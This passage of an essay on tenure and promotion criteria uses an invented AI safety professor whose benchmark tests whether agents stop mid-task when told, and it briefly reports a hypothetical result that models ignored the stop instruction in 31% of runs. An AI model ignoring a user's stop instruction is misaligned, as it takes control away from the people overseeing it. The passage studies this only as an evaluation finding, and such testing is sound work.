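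Henry Reichman of the American Association of University Professors objected to the proposal, telling Inside Higher Ed that tenure exists to protect academic freedom rather than to reward achievement, and that the plan was "basically about making money". His complaint about money hardly applies to free software, but it would apply to a professor who sells evaluations to AI companies. Carter replied that the new criteria would be optional and wouldn't hurt anyone who ignored them. That may be hard to guarantee if candidates with patents and start-ups begin to set the standard.

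The recommendations aren't binding, and the people who voted for them don't control tenure at their universities. The University of Arizona, a member of the coalition, has promotion criteria that define scholarship to include integration and application as well as discovery. But these categories are close to Boyer's, so the coalition may have had little influence on the criteria.

### What the fields agree on

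A few rules recur often enough that a candidate could present them as normal academic practice:

- Agree early, preferably in writing, on how the department will treat the work.
- Have reviewers examine the work itself, in the form that users see.
- Include a reviewer who knows this kind of output, and explain to the others why the dossier looks unusual.
- If no referee checked the work before release, have experts check it afterwards.
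- Have the candidate explain what is new and what they personally did.
- Treat evidence of influence as separate from evidence of quality.

The fields disagree about which category the work belongs in. McCall and colleagues suggest either adding a fourth category for public engagement or recognizing it within research, teaching and service. PTIE opposes a fourth category. At a research university, PTIE's position is probably better for the candidate. A new category would be easy to find on the form, but committees would not be used to giving it much weight and could easily come to treat it as a second kind of service.

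### One evaluation suite under each field's rules

Suppose an assistant professor leads a team of 12 that releases 300 tasks for testing whether AI agents admit their mistakes. Anyone can download the tasks and scoring code, and a 60-page public report describes the results for five models. The team hasn't published a refereed paper. A government institute that had no part in designing the suite now uses it.

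The table estimates how the suite and the report would fare if a computing department borrowed each rule.

| Source of the rule | Evaluation suite | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| American Historical Association | Research, if experts approve it after release | Research, on the same condition |
| PTIE | Research, as software or a data product | Not clearly covered |
| Modern Language Association (2012) | Research, if the candidate can show its rigour; possibly some service credit too | The same, as part of the project |
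| Conference on College Composition and Communication | Not research until it has had peer review | Not research until it has had peer review |
| American Sociological Association | A possible example of applied research | Public communication of original research; the department chooses the heading |
| University of Iowa | Not eligible, because no partner helped to create it | Not eligible, for the same reason |
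| Virginia Tech's extension line | Outreach | Outreach |

The historians' rule is the most generous overall. It covers both parts of the project, doesn't require a refereed paper, and allows for work that keeps changing. PTIE's list is more explicit about software and data, but it may not cover the report, which contains the findings.

Virginia Tech's extension line gives the least credit because everything goes in the service section. Iowa's guidelines don't apply to the suite, so the department would use its ordinary rules. Iowa's approach might well be the most helpful of all if the institute had asked for the suite and helped choose the tasks, and if such partnerships made up much of the candidate's record. The candidate would then have a signed memorandum and referees who had been told what to look for, whereas a historian may have only an association's statement that the department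 should be open-minded.

Whichever rule the department borrows, someone still has to judge the suite's quality. A reviewer using Glassick's criteria would check whether the team defined "admitting a mistake" clearly, knew about earlier honesty tests, and compared its automatic scores with human judgements. The reviewer would also ask whether the results were new and important, whether outsiders could run the tasks, and whether the team was frank about what the suite misses.

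### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is how quickly AI work ages. An expert can review a museum catalogue or a digital edition of a novel in year six and see much the same thing readers saw in year two. But by year six, the five models in the team's report may no longer be available and newer ones may pass nearly every task, so a reviewer would have to imagine how difficult and useful the suite was when it came out.

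Post-publication review has to happen soon after release. The American Historical Association allows for staggered assessment, and a computing department could apply this by asking two outside experts for short, dated reviews within a few months of release, discussing them at the next annual review, and keeping them for the tenure dossier. These reviews take up experts' time for a case that may never reach a vote, so they make sense only for a candidate's one or two main projects.

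The historians' category for ongoing projects needs a similar change. Candidates describe the state of the project at the start and end of the review period, but a benchmark may be most useful between those points, so the description should cover that time too. Iowa looks for evidence that a project continues after the research ends. This is a poor test for benchmarks, because a team that retires a misleading one helps its users.

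Judging work in its own medium is also harder for an AI evaluation than for a website, which anyone can open. Running 300 tasks on five models at, say, $2 per task per model would cost $3,000, and referees usually work for little or nothing. The Modern Language Association advises against judging digital work from snapshots, but for an AI evaluation a snapshot may be the best evidence available. If the team archives the original tasks, model answers and scores, a referee can check a sample of the scoring years later without paying to run the models or needing access to a retired one.

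Large teams also make it harder to verify what a candidate contributed. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Evaluating Digital Scholarship* mentions librarians, archivists, technology experts and students as members of digital humanities teams. A candidate's own account of their role may be enough when the team is small and the department can ask the other members. That account is much weaker evidence for a project as large as Humanity's Last Exam, and somebody else needs to confirm it.

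Borrowing the standard for community engagement could do harm. Iowa's "gold standard" is a partner who is equally involved from the choice of topic to the end of the project. This works well when the partner is a clinic that wants better care for its patients. But if the partner is the company whose model the professor is testing, equal involvement gives it influence over the questions, methods and published results, and a committee that rewarded this would be rewarding a loss of independence. An AI safety academic using Iowa's approach should look for a partner who depends on the test being accurate, such as a regulator or a hospital that is deciding whether to use the model.

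## Assembling and judging the dossier

Nora Lind is an invented assistant professor of computer science at an American research university with a procedure like that of the University of Illinois. She started in August 2021. Her department will send her case to outside experts in the summer of 2027, a year later than usual because the university paused her clock for a government post. Her record contains:

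- 14 refereed conference papers, nine from before July 2026 and five since
- a benchmark of 800 tasks, released in 2023, that tests whether AI agents stop when a user tells them to
- a software library for running tests of this kind
- a confidential red-team report for an AI company
- one appearance before a legislative committee
- nine months at a government AI institute

Recent successful candidates in her department had 15 to 20 papers, so her papers alone don't settle the case.

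### Choosing a heading for each output

Two of Lind's 14 papers describe other items on her list. One introduces the benchmark. The other, from late 2026, explains the search method behind the red-team report without revealing the company's results. If she claims "14 papers, a benchmark and a red-team report", she counts the benchmark's design and the search method twice. A careful reader will notice and may start to doubt the rest of her claims.

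She can still mention a project in several places if each entry adds something. The benchmark paper covers the idea and the first results, while a line under "Other" can cover four years of corrections and new versions. Her testimony explaining the benchmark's results to legislators goes under service, and the experiment behind those results stays under research. The legislators' final report cites the benchmark, and she can use that citation once, as evidence of influence.

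The library belongs under research because its design solved the problem of interrupting an agent at the same step in every run. Helping users install it is service. The government post is mostly service too, but she can list the public guidance document she co-wrote there as research because it contains a new rule for how many times to repeat a test. The confidential report goes on the CV as consulting, with its date and general subject. The method paper already gives her whatever research credit the project can earn.

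### Saying who did what

Readers outside computing can't work out Lind's share from the order of authors. Amato and colleagues write that some subfields of computing list authors by contribution, theorists list them alphabetically, and other groups put the senior author last. When Whitman College's personnel committee reviewed new guidelines for computer science, it asked for consistent wording that tells candidates to clarify their contributions, according to *Scholarship guidelines*, a blog post by the professor who drafted the guidelines.

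Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, suggests that large groups name roles as laboratory scientists do, such as analysis, validation, writing and funding acquisition. But "analysis" could mean an afternoon or a year, so Lind adds amounts where she can:

> I proposed the benchmark and designed its scoring rule. I wrote 150 of the 800 tasks and led the writing of the paper. Two of my doctoral students wrote the other tasks and most of the code. One of them has handled corrections since 2025.

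She should show this to her co-authors before she submits it, because a disagreement is much easier to resolve in May than in October, after a letter has contradicted her.

Her statement about the library also needs a sentence on AI, for example that the team used AI tools for about half the code it has added since 2025 and that a person reviewed every change. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist and former department chair, predicts in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that once departments use such disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. If so, a co-author's account will be better evidence than the candidate's own.

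### A table of claims and weak points

Before writing the research statement, Lind fills in a table for her own use. The last column is the most useful because someone on the committee will probably raise the points in it.

| Output and heading | Claim | Evidence | Who can vouch | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 other papers (research) | New ways to test agents during long tasks | The papers and their public reviews | Independent professors | Several appeared after AI had made papers much easier to write |
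| Benchmark and its paper (research) | First test to give the stop instruction in the middle of a task | Public data; results in four developers' system cards | A professor elsewhere who has run it | The newest models pass nearly every task |
| Library (research; user support as service) | Interrupts every run at the same step, so results are comparable | Archived releases; three named outside groups that rely on it | A user who has never written with her | No refereed paper; students and AI tools wrote most of the code |
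| Red-team report (consulting) and its method paper (research) | A faster way to search for failures | The paper; a one-page summary that the company approved | The company's head of testing | The committee can't read the findings |
| Testimony (service) | Explained to legislators why the timing of the instruction matters | Transcript; the legislators' report | Committee staff | It contained no new research |
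| Government post (service) and guidance document (research) | Devised the rule for repeating tests | The guidance, with four named authors | Her supervisor there | One public document from nine months |

She can fix some weak points, for example by having people check the library's scores by hand. But she can't fix the fact that the committee can't assess the report, and she would do better to admit this than to hint at how important the report was.

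### Two versions of one paragraph

Here is a poor paragraph for Lind's research statement:

> My research has transformed how the field thinks about AI safety. My benchmark is the standard test of agent safety, with over 240 citations and 50,000 downloads, and every major AI company uses it. I also created a leading open-source library, carried out a confidential evaluation for a top AI developer, and advised legislators and the government.

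A historian on the campus committee would learn from this that Lind is busy, but not what she found. An expert would see that the benchmark tests one behaviour rather than "agent safety", and that "every major AI company" means four companies. The download figure has no source. The last sentence lists three outputs without giving evidence for any of them.

A better version covers less:

> In earlier tests, AI agents received the instruction to stop before they began work. We gave it in the middle of a task, and models that had passed the earlier tests ignored it in 31% of runs (paper 4). I designed the scoring rule, which distinguishes stopping at once from finishing the current step. People who re-scored 200 answers disagreed with our code on nine. Four developers have reported results on the benchmark, and 27 of 60 citing papers that I picked at random had run it. The newest models pass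 nearly every task, so the benchmark no longer ranks them. Paper 12 examines which tasks became easy first, and why.

This version gives the finding before the numbers, and a reader can check nearly every sentence. Lind also admits that the benchmark has aged, and can explain the problem before a referee brings it up. Admitting weaknesses carries some risk if other candidates boast and the readers are in a hurry. But the statement usually also goes to the external letter writers, who are the most likely to recognise an exaggeration.

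### Stanford's annotated CV

A research statement has room for only a few outputs, so some of the evidence has to go in the CV. At the National Academies workshop, Steven Goodman described an annotated CV that Stanford's medical school offers its candidates. Candidates add short notes to ordinary entries, for example to show whether the code and data are public, and can describe what they did to make the research reliable. Goodman called this "a very light touch" and argued that a university can't value such work if nobody can see it.

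The optional items include links to protocols, analysis plans, code, data, peer review reports and recordings of talks, according to the Stanford Program on Research Rigor and Reproducibility's *Highlighting Candidates' Use of Practices to Enhance Research Rigor and Reproducibility*. For the accompanying statement, the programme recommends describing practices such as independent checks of code and figures, documented reuse of shared material, and a laboratory manual that teaches these habits to new members. Stanford Medicine's *How to Organize Your CV/Candidate's Statement* calls the CV and statement the candidate's voice in the review. Both go to the referees and then to every committee.

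The scheme is for medical researchers, so some items, such as the registration of clinical trials, have no use here. Lind could adapt the rest:

> Paper 4 is a 2023 conference paper with six authors. The data and code are public, with a permanent identifier for each version, and so are the reviews. A group at another university independently repeated the main result in 2024. Three later benchmarks use the scoring rule. I contributed the idea, the scoring rule and 150 tasks, and I was the lead writer.

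These notes add about 50 words to each entry, which is fine for five papers but becomes tiresome with 14. They show only that material exists. A weak paper with public code gets the same note as a strong one, so somebody still has to open the links to judge the quality.

### Who may write the letters

Universities want external letters from people who have no stake in the result. The University of Arizona's *Letters from Independent External Reviewers and Collaborators* (2026) excludes anyone who has written a book, article, abstract or grant proposal with the candidate in the last five years. It also excludes anyone with a significant financial or personal interest in the candidate or the work, and former supervisors, mentors and close co-workers, however long ago the relationship was. The University of Windsor's *Conflict of Interest and Arm's Length* (2025) uses six years instead of five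 and also excludes anyone who plans to work with the candidate soon.

Rules like these can exclude most of the people who know an AI safety benchmark well from writing letters. Suppose 40 people outside Lind's university have used her benchmark or library enough to judge it. Sixteen have written a paper or grant proposal with her since 2022. Of the other 24, ten work at AI companies or government institutes, and six are students, postdocs or assistant professors. That leaves eight senior academics. If half of them decline, the department can't get the five letters it needs without asking people who know the work less well.

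The ten laboratory researchers are the obvious people to ask, and the Computing Research Association's advice supports asking them. Amato and colleagues note that much computing research comes from large groups with unusual resources, and that many academics spend time in company and government laboratories. An engineer who runs a developer's tests before each release may know better than any professor where Lind's scoring goes wrong.

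University rules can allow this, with some paperwork. IU Indianapolis' *External Reviewer Guidelines and Notes* give preference to tenured reviewers but let the chair explain why someone from an institution without tenure is suitable. The chair should also describe the reviewer's equivalent academic rank, which matters at universities such as Arizona, where reviewers must be at least one rank above the candidate. For Lind's engineer, the chair might write that the engineer leads a team of 12, has published on agent testing for ten years, and has never worked with Lind or paid her. Two of the ten work for the company that commissioned her red-team report, so the department should leave them off the independent list. Adding the other eight doubles the pool to 16.

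Lind should also think about how many names to suggest. At Arizona, no more than half the reviewers can come from the candidate's list, and anyone whom both the candidate and the department suggest counts as the candidate's. If she named all eight senior academics and the department wanted six letters, it could use only three of them. Naming only the three who know her work best would leave the other five for the department to find on its own. *External Letters*, a guide for candidates, advises choosing people who can place the work in its field rather than the most prestigious names.

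Mass authorship and joint position papers are both common in AI safety, so they need separate treatment. The University of Arizona's *Required Template for Letter to Solicit Independent External Reviewers* (2024) doesn't treat co-authors of papers with very many authors as collaborators unless they worked together closely and directly. It also exempts co-authors of publications that aren't research, such as reviews and commentaries. The university's 2026 instructions to department heads don't repeat either exception, so a department there should ask before relying on either one.

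#### Letters from collaborators

The University of Arizona gives collaborators' letters their own place in the dossier. In an older template, the university asks collaborators how important the candidate's contributions were and how they fit into the candidate's wider research. This is a sensible division, with independent experts judging whether the benchmark is good and co-authors confirming that Lind designed its scoring rule.

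The company's head of testing and Lind's supervisor at the institute could write under this arrangement too. But the request must come from the department head or committee chair, because Arizona excludes unsolicited letters and any the candidate requested. If Lind asked her supervisor for a letter in 2025, while memories were fresh, she should keep it and give the department head the supervisor's name. The supervisor can then reuse the text in a letter the university will accept.

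#### Asking about data and software

A letter writer who gets a standard request will probably write about the papers. Puebla and colleagues recommend asking specifically for comments on data and software, and saying that the institution considers them important contributions. But the request mustn't suggest an answer. The University of Oregon's *External Review Letters* prohibits leading statements about the quality of the work or the expected result, and requires that every reviewer get the same materials, including the department's promotion criteria.

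A paragraph that meets both conditions might read:

> Dr Lind's record includes a public benchmark and an evaluation library, which our criteria treat as research. Please examine them directly. What is new in their design? Are the results correct, as far as you can tell? Who uses them, and for what? What are their main weaknesses? If you have not run them, or do not feel able to judge them, please tell us.

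The first sentence categorizes the work without praising it. The questions are factual, which matters because recommendation letters in computer science are seldom neutral. Fortnow says writers are as positive as they can be without lying, so readers have to infer what the writer really thinks. Many letters now also seem to be written by AI. A commenter on Fortnow's post would ignore any such letter and assume that the writer didn't think much of the candidate, which penalizes the candidate for the writer's use of AI. A writer who reports running the library on two models and finding a scoring error has at least given the committee something it can verify.

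The department can also enclose a short guide to its standards. Whitman wrote its computer science guidelines for letter writers as well as candidates, and limited them to three pages plus references. Grinnell College's equivalent ran to 21 pages. The blog post's author appreciated the limit after writing a first external letter for another institution.

### What the committee should do

Puebla and colleagues' ten rules start well before anyone submits a dossier. A university should state which kinds of scholarship it values, learn from institutions that have already changed their procedures, use job advertisements and CV forms to invite applicants to list data and software, and let departments adapt the details. It should give committees written guidance on what to assess: technical competence, innovation, service to groups that promote open data and software, and teaching others good practice.

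The committee should include people who can assess data and software, or bring in outside reviewers if the university has none. One named member should be responsible for a written assessment of those outputs, so that they aren't overlooked in favor of papers. The candidate supplies a narrative and a few measures with their sources, preferably open databases. Afterwards the university should review how the process worked and publish what it learned.

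Nobody seems to have tested whether these recommendations change decisions. Puebla and colleagues also concede that no simple rule exists for weighing data and software against the rest of a case. For work that can't be public, they advise candidates to describe the steps they took to share what they could, or to justify sharing nothing. Lind can point to the method paper and the approved summary.

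Suppose Lind's committee gives the job to a colleague who works on operating systems and has never written with her. He reads the benchmark paper, checks 40 answers against the scoring rule and finds two mistakes. That suggests an error rate of 5%, but with so few answers the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. He then turns to Lind's check of 200 answers, which narrows the range to about 2% to 8%. He concludes that the scoring is good enough to support a 31% failure rate, but not to distinguish two models whose scores are one point apart. The committee could not have learned this from the citation counts of the 14 papers.

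### The cost in time

At the National Academies workshop, Goodman said that finding time for committees to read more closely, if they stop counting papers, was an obvious problem that people were avoiding. Keith Yamamoto of the University of California, San Francisco, suggested replacing committees that represent the whole university with small groups of experts in the subject.

Assigning one person saves the committee time. In Lind's case, the colleague might spend roughly two hours on the paper, three checking answers, three installing and running the library, two on its record of errors and corrections, and four writing his assessment, for a total of 14 hours. If all five committee members did the same, it would take 70 hours. If the other four each spent an hour reading and questioning his assessment instead, the total would be 18.

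Using one reader saves work, but that person's taste can then determine how everyone sees the benchmark. The committee should hold its reader to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the letter writers, and put the assessment in writing so that others can challenge it. Yamamoto's small groups have a similar drawback in a field where many people know one another. Experts probably belong at department level, and people from other fields at higher levels, where their distance from the candidate is useful.

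Eighteen hours is still a lot for a committee with several cases a year. According to Harvard CMSA's report, its own proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. A department that lacks time to examine every output could examine one or two that the candidate chooses. The debate about AI-written papers has also been moving toward this approach.

### When papers are cheap

Committees have always counted papers partly because counting is quick. Fortnow repeats a saying that deans can't read but can count, and adds that computer scientists too often do the same. The count has recently become much less informative. The public list for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference,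 rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. STOC's organisers worry most that AI lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

#### At most three works

A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. Fortnow, who quotes the statement, thinks it would be a reasonable policy for departments to follow.

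Lind's colleague, also invented, has 30 papers, ten from before July 2026 and 20 since. A committee that counts would compare the colleague's 30 with Lind's 14. Under the proposal, it would consider 13 works by the colleague and 12 by Lind, so it would have to argue about their content. If the colleague's 20 recent papers are all excellent, the limit would hide some real achievement, but a committee with time to read all 20 wouldn't need the limit.

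Limits on how many papers an applicant may submit are older than the current worry. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, describes European hiring committees that ask applicants to attach three papers and judge the quality of past work from those. The main German and Dutch research funders also limit how many publications an applicant may attach, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Huiberts argues that this changes what young researchers do, because a new paper is worth writing only if it is better than their third best. The limits are less common than the essay's confident tone suggests. Every hiring committee Huiberts served on used them, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. A limit also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the papers. As a department chair, Fortnow asked applicants for a single paper and wasn't sure that people always read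 it.

The proposal as Fortnow quotes it doesn't define "work", and the definition matters a lot for Lind. Her benchmark dates from 2023, so the limit doesn't affect it. She can submit the library's 2027 version with two recent papers if it counts as a work, but not if only papers count. A limit also suits people with one outstanding output better than those whose main contribution is steady upkeep, since years of small corrections don't form a single item to submit.

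#### Explaining the work

The theory faculty also want departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their chosen works, for example through a blackboard talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* go further and require a 20- to 30-minute video with every submission, in which a human author, visible on screen, explains the results, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

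A tenure committee could ask Lind for the same kind of explanation, such as why her scoring rule treats finishing the current step differently from stopping at once, and which tasks she would drop today. The committee shouldn't copy the rule on poor talks, though. Questions and answers are a fairer test than a performance, because a person can understand a subject well and still be nervous or be speaking a third language.

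#### Whether artifacts gain

If papers are easy to produce, a committee needs other signs of a serious contribution, and outside users are a good one. This would seem to help people who make benchmarks and tools. Harvard CMSA's report recommends that mathematics departments credit the maintenance of open projects, resources that serve the community, and exposition, because producing theorems is no longer sufficient evidence on its own.

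AI can write benchmark tasks as easily as it writes papers. A set of 800 tasks took months of work in 2023, but a model could now draft one in an afternoon. Letter writers may reasonably wonder whether anybody checked the tasks, and the number of tasks is as weak a sign of careful work as the number of papers. AI can also draft written testimony and long technical reports, so the same doubts apply to them.

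Lind is fairly safe from this doubt, because others were using her benchmark before the flood began and she can show how she checked the scoring. An assistant professor who starts in 2027 won't have that advantage. So artifacts as a class probably gain little. Only artifacts with independent users and documented checks gain, and both take time to build up.

### The verdict under two rules

Lind's case looks quite different depending on what the department counts as research. Under a papers-first rule, tenure is based on refereed papers, and everything else is supporting evidence or service. Under a broad rule, any output counts as research if experts can examine it and find it good.

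| Output | Papers-first rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | The main basis: 14, against a usual 15 to 20 | Research; the committee reads a selection closely |
| Benchmark | One of the 14 papers, with unusually many citations | A central contribution, including its upkeep |
| Library | Supporting evidence | Research, in proportion to Lind's share |
| Confidential report | Nothing beyond the method paper | Nothing beyond the method paper |
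| Testimony | Service | Service, and evidence that the benchmark had influence |
| Government post | Service | Guidance document as research, the rest as service |

Under the papers-first rule, the case is close. Lind is one paper below the usual range, so the letters will probably decide the case. If two of the five letter writers call the benchmark important, she is more likely than not to get tenure. If the writers discuss only her other papers and find them solid but ordinary, she could well be denied. The government post can also hurt her if a reader counts papers per year and forgets that her tenure clock was stopped.

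The broad rule improves her chances but also exposes her work to closer scrutiny. If the assigned colleague had found that the scoring code was wrong on 60 of 200 answers, her main result would be in serious doubt, as would the library and the guidance that relied on it. A papers-first committee might never have noticed the error, because it would have trusted the conference's referees and not opened the files. A candidate who asks for broad criteria should want someone to examine her files, and should check them herself beforehand.

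The broad rule can also turn into a longer list of demands. If Lind gets tenure with papers, a benchmark, a library and a government post, the next candidate may hear that all four are necessary. According to the National Academies, people in the Netherlands call this the "five-legged sheep" problem. Goodman answered that leaders have to present the criteria as different ways to succeed. Michael Dougherty of the University of Maryland said that his department's revised guidelines state this explicitly.

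### Signs of a bad review

Reviewers who give Lind too little credit will probably describe the library as "tools" without any sign that anyone ran it. They may treat the benchmark as too easy because today's models pass it, or mention the nine months in government only as a gap. If all five letters discuss the papers and none mentions the benchmark, the referees may not have been asked about it. Goodman said that referees often ignore Stanford's ban on publication statistics, so a letter that rests on the h-index may reflect the writer's habits rather than any reading of the dossier.

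The signs of too much credit are different. The report may quote download counts without a source, or call the company's praise for the confidential evaluation an independent assessment. It may count the 31% result three times, as a paper, as testimony and as influence on policy. It may credit Lind with code her students wrote. A review that lists no weaknesses is suspicious in itself, since Lind's own table lists one in every row.

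Higher-level committees can look for both faults without knowing about AI. They can ask which member examined the benchmark and library, how long it took, and what that member learned that wasn't already in Lind's statement. If the member learned nothing new, they can send the case back to the department before they vote.

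## Changing the rules

Changing the handbook is not enough for a department that wants to judge candidates like Nora Lind under the broad rule, because the college can reject its recommendations and external reviewers will apply the standards they know unless someone asks them not to. Reform also takes time. WPI's professors debated their new policy on promotion to full professor for three years before approving it in 2017 (Demetry, Lingo and Skorinko, 2020, *What is valued and who is valued for promotion*). The University of Maryland's psychology department worked on its new rules from 2017 to 2022. An assistant professor who arrives when such a debate begins could spend half of a six-year probation under the old rules.

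### Five steps for a department

The department should start by defining which outputs can count as research. A clause for a computing department might read:

> Research includes public software, datasets, benchmarks and reports that contain a new idea, method or finding. The department will ask experts to judge the quality of this work, whether or not a journal or conference has reviewed it. Candidates may submit it in place of some papers but don't have to.

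The word "public" excludes confidential reports, and requiring something new excludes routine testing. A few examples of what doesn't count would help. An outside expert who audited WPI's policy recommended including them, but the professors who followed up the audit listed only things that do count. Such a list is easier to agree on, but it leaves the committee to decide doubtful cases.

The next step is to say how reviewers will judge quality. The audit found that WPI's policy named products of scholarship without saying what would show that they were good. The professors drafted a matrix that lists the typical products, evidence of quality and evidence of impact for each kind of scholarship. For a benchmark, the matrix might list the tasks and scoring code, a check of the scores by independent experts, and a fault that a developer found by running it. WPI also collected successful dossiers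 and explained how each one had met the criteria. The university had a $1 million grant for the wider project and paid members of its summer working groups for about a week each, according to WPI's *Equity in our Associate-to-Full promotion systems* (2023).

The department then has to get the college to agree. This was unusually easy at WPI, where one policy and one committee cover promotion to full professor across the university. *MSU to reimagine faculty promotion and advancement through national MA3 Challenge grant* (Ball, 2026) describes how Michigan State University, which is much larger, plans to write central guidance and have a few pilot colleges adapt it to their disciplines. A single department could vote on a draft and ask the dean to confirm in writing that the college will apply it. Without that confirmation, a candidate could follow the new rules for years and then be turned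 down by the college.

Letter writers also need the new criteria, with a request to use them instead of their own university's. WPI's working group asked for more care with this. A university can be slow to do it even after changing its policy. WPI had drafted new instructions to letter writers by 2023, but some of the working groups' proposals were still waiting for committee approval.

Finally, the department should review the results, and it should decide before the new rules take effect what to record. Useful records include who applied, which outputs they submitted, whether the letters discussed those outputs, and how each committee voted. A department with two tenure cases a year will have only six after three years, too few for a success rate to mean much. Rereading the six files would be more informative. If no letter mentioned the candidate's software, for example, the briefing failed,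 whatever the committee decided. The department should expect to make changes. In the European University Association's *How can research organisations advance and sustain research and academic career assessment*, Iris Uribesalgo writes that successful reformers know their first solution will need refining.

### Worcester's promotion figures

WPI's results are the most widely quoted. Laurie Leshin, its former president, told the National Academies workshop that three times as many professors won promotion in the three years after the policy changed as in the three years before, and six times as many women. The university has reported smaller increases for women elsewhere.

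| Source | Periods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leshin's talk | Three years before and after | Promotions tripled; those of women rose sixfold, to 55% of the total |
| Demetry and colleagues | 2015–2017 and 2018–2020 | Promotions of women rose fourfold |
| WPI's 2023 slides | 2013–2017 and 2018–2022 | Women's share of promotions rose from 30% to 45% |

Small numbers could explain much of the difference between fourfold and sixfold. The scale on the chart by Demetry and colleagues stops at 14 promotions. If 12 women won promotion in the later period, that would be a fourfold increase from three but a sixfold increase from two.

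A larger problem is that more people applied after the change. If three times as many professors apply, promotions can triple even if the committee is as strict as before. Encouraging good candidates to apply is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the committee now values different work. The success rate among applicants would be better evidence. Skorinko's *Expansion of Promotion Metrics* gives rates of 56% for women and 78% for men before the reform, and WPI reports that the gap has since narrowed. But each year's figure covers the previous ten years, so about half of the cases behind the 2022 figure came before the new policy.

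Some of the increase was probably temporary. Many of those promoted under the new policy had been associate professors for more than 15 years. A university that normally promotes four people a year would promote 12 in three years. If another 18 people whom the old rules had discouraged from applying were also promoted in the first three years of a new policy, the total would rise to 30. Promotions could then fall back towards four a year.

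At about the same time, WPI also changed how professors elect the promotion committee, let a candidate's supporters attend every discussion of the case, set up mentoring and trained the committee to recognise bias. The university's external research funding grew by 60% between 2015 and 2019, which may have strengthened some dossiers. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and without a similar university that had no new policy, it can't show what would have happened anyway. The low starting point may also be misleading, because professors who knew in 2016 that better rules were coming had a good reason to wait to apply.

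None of these figures is about tenure, and professors' dissatisfaction at WPI was not with the tenure system. According to WPI, women there were already getting tenure at a slightly higher rate than men.

The wider definition of scholarship probably helped some people whose work the old criteria undervalued, though nobody can say how many. WPI's promotion announcements mentioned patents, apps and work for industry as well as basic research. In surveys, a larger share of successful candidates than before said their case had emphasised something other than the scholarship of discovery. Satisfaction with the promotion process rose among white professors between 2017 and 2021, but fell among professors of colour.

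### Maryland without the metrics

WPI added new kinds of work to its criteria, whereas the University of Maryland's psychology department mainly changed how it judges research. Michael Dougherty, the department's chair, was responding to psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers repeated earlier experiments and could not reproduce many published findings. Rewarding people for the number and prominence of their papers gives them little reason to check whether their results are reliable.

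In April 2022 the University of Maryland's Department of Psychology made open science a core criterion for tenure and promotion, as SPARC's *The University of Maryland Department of Psychology Leads the Way* (2022) reports. It removed reputational metrics such as citation counts and journal impact factors. The department's tenure criteria (2022) instruct reviewers to judge the substance of a candidate's contributions instead of relying on "summary metrics", and are explicitly not a checklist. The department changed its hiring and merit reviews to match, so that new professors wouldn't be hired for one kind of work and judged on another.

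The version for promotion to full professor is also addressed to college and university committees and external letter writers, which is sensible because they could otherwise bring the metrics back. It also has a route for professors who contribute mainly through teaching and service.

With this change, a department would no longer hold a low h-index against someone who builds evaluation tools, but the candidate couldn't rely on a benchmark paper's 1,000 citations either. They would have to explain what the benchmark revealed and why others can trust it, which is harder but more relevant.

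Dougherty, who led the reform, says that professors want to do the right thing and respond well when the department supports them. His account is encouraging, but the department doesn't seem to have published figures on how tenure decisions or research practices have changed. He is now trying to spread the idea through the Council of Graduate Departments of Psychology, according to Social Science Space's *Quick Insight* (2026). The council's principles for hiring, promotion and tenure date from this year. If many departments adopt them, Maryland's candidates will have more letter writers who are used to working without metrics.

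### The MA3 Challenge

WPI and Maryland changed their rules on their own, but several foundations are now paying other American universities to change theirs. *Advancing the Future of Academic Reward Systems* (2026), from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, announced the first six awards of the Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement (MA3) Challenge in March 2026, each worth $250,000. The Open Research Community Accelerator (ORCA) runs the challenge with the academy and the Aspen Institute.

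The organisers wanted to avoid paying for more discussion. The winners have two years and can spend no more than half the money on planning. A university administrator must lead or formally support each project. In Retraction Watch's *$1.5 million program targets changes to academic incentives*, ORCA's Caitlin Schleicher said reform often stalls over who should start it, because professors control academic standards but administrators have to signal that change is welcome.

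In *Strong Momentum for Reform in the U.S*, Schleicher reports nearly 100 full proposals, so only about 6% won. That shows plenty of interest in reform, although the $250,000 on offer was probably part of the appeal.

Three of the six projects are particularly relevant to AI safety academics.

The University of California, Santa Cruz is writing guidelines for judging open-source software, open science and science communication in merit reviews and promotion. James Davis, a computer scientist who directs the campus's Center for Research in Open Source Software, helps lead the project. UC Santa Cruz (2026) acknowledges that its existing merit reviews heavily favour peer-reviewed papers and citations. The project also includes training for reviewers and consultation with the Academic Senate, the body through which professors help govern the university. It builds on guidelines for community-engaged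 scholarship that the campus adopted in 2023. Of the six projects, this one could be the most useful to people who maintain libraries for testing AI models, if other universities copied it.

The Columbia Climate School plans new criteria, dossier templates and training that give more weight to policy engagement, community partnerships and public communication. Like many AI safety academics, climate researchers advise governments on an urgent technical subject and work across several disciplines. A dossier template that includes policy engagement could work for both groups, but it will matter whether the template lists that engagement under research or service.

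Stanford Medicine's project is about evidence-to-action research, which turns existing knowledge into policy or practice. The school plans to revise its appointment and promotion procedures, write new criteria, train its committees, and offer seed funding and an award. Some departments still use publication metrics, despite a school-wide rule that strips them from dossiers. Training and money may influence those departments more than another rule would.

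None of the three seems to have published results yet, but they are less than a year into two-year grants. Even if a project finishes on time in 2028, few tenure decisions will have been made under its rules by then. The organisers opened a second round in September 2026, again with awards of $250,000. *Modernizing Academic Appointment and Advancement (MA3) Challenge* lists an application deadline of 8 January 2027.

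### DORA, CoARA and the Netherlands

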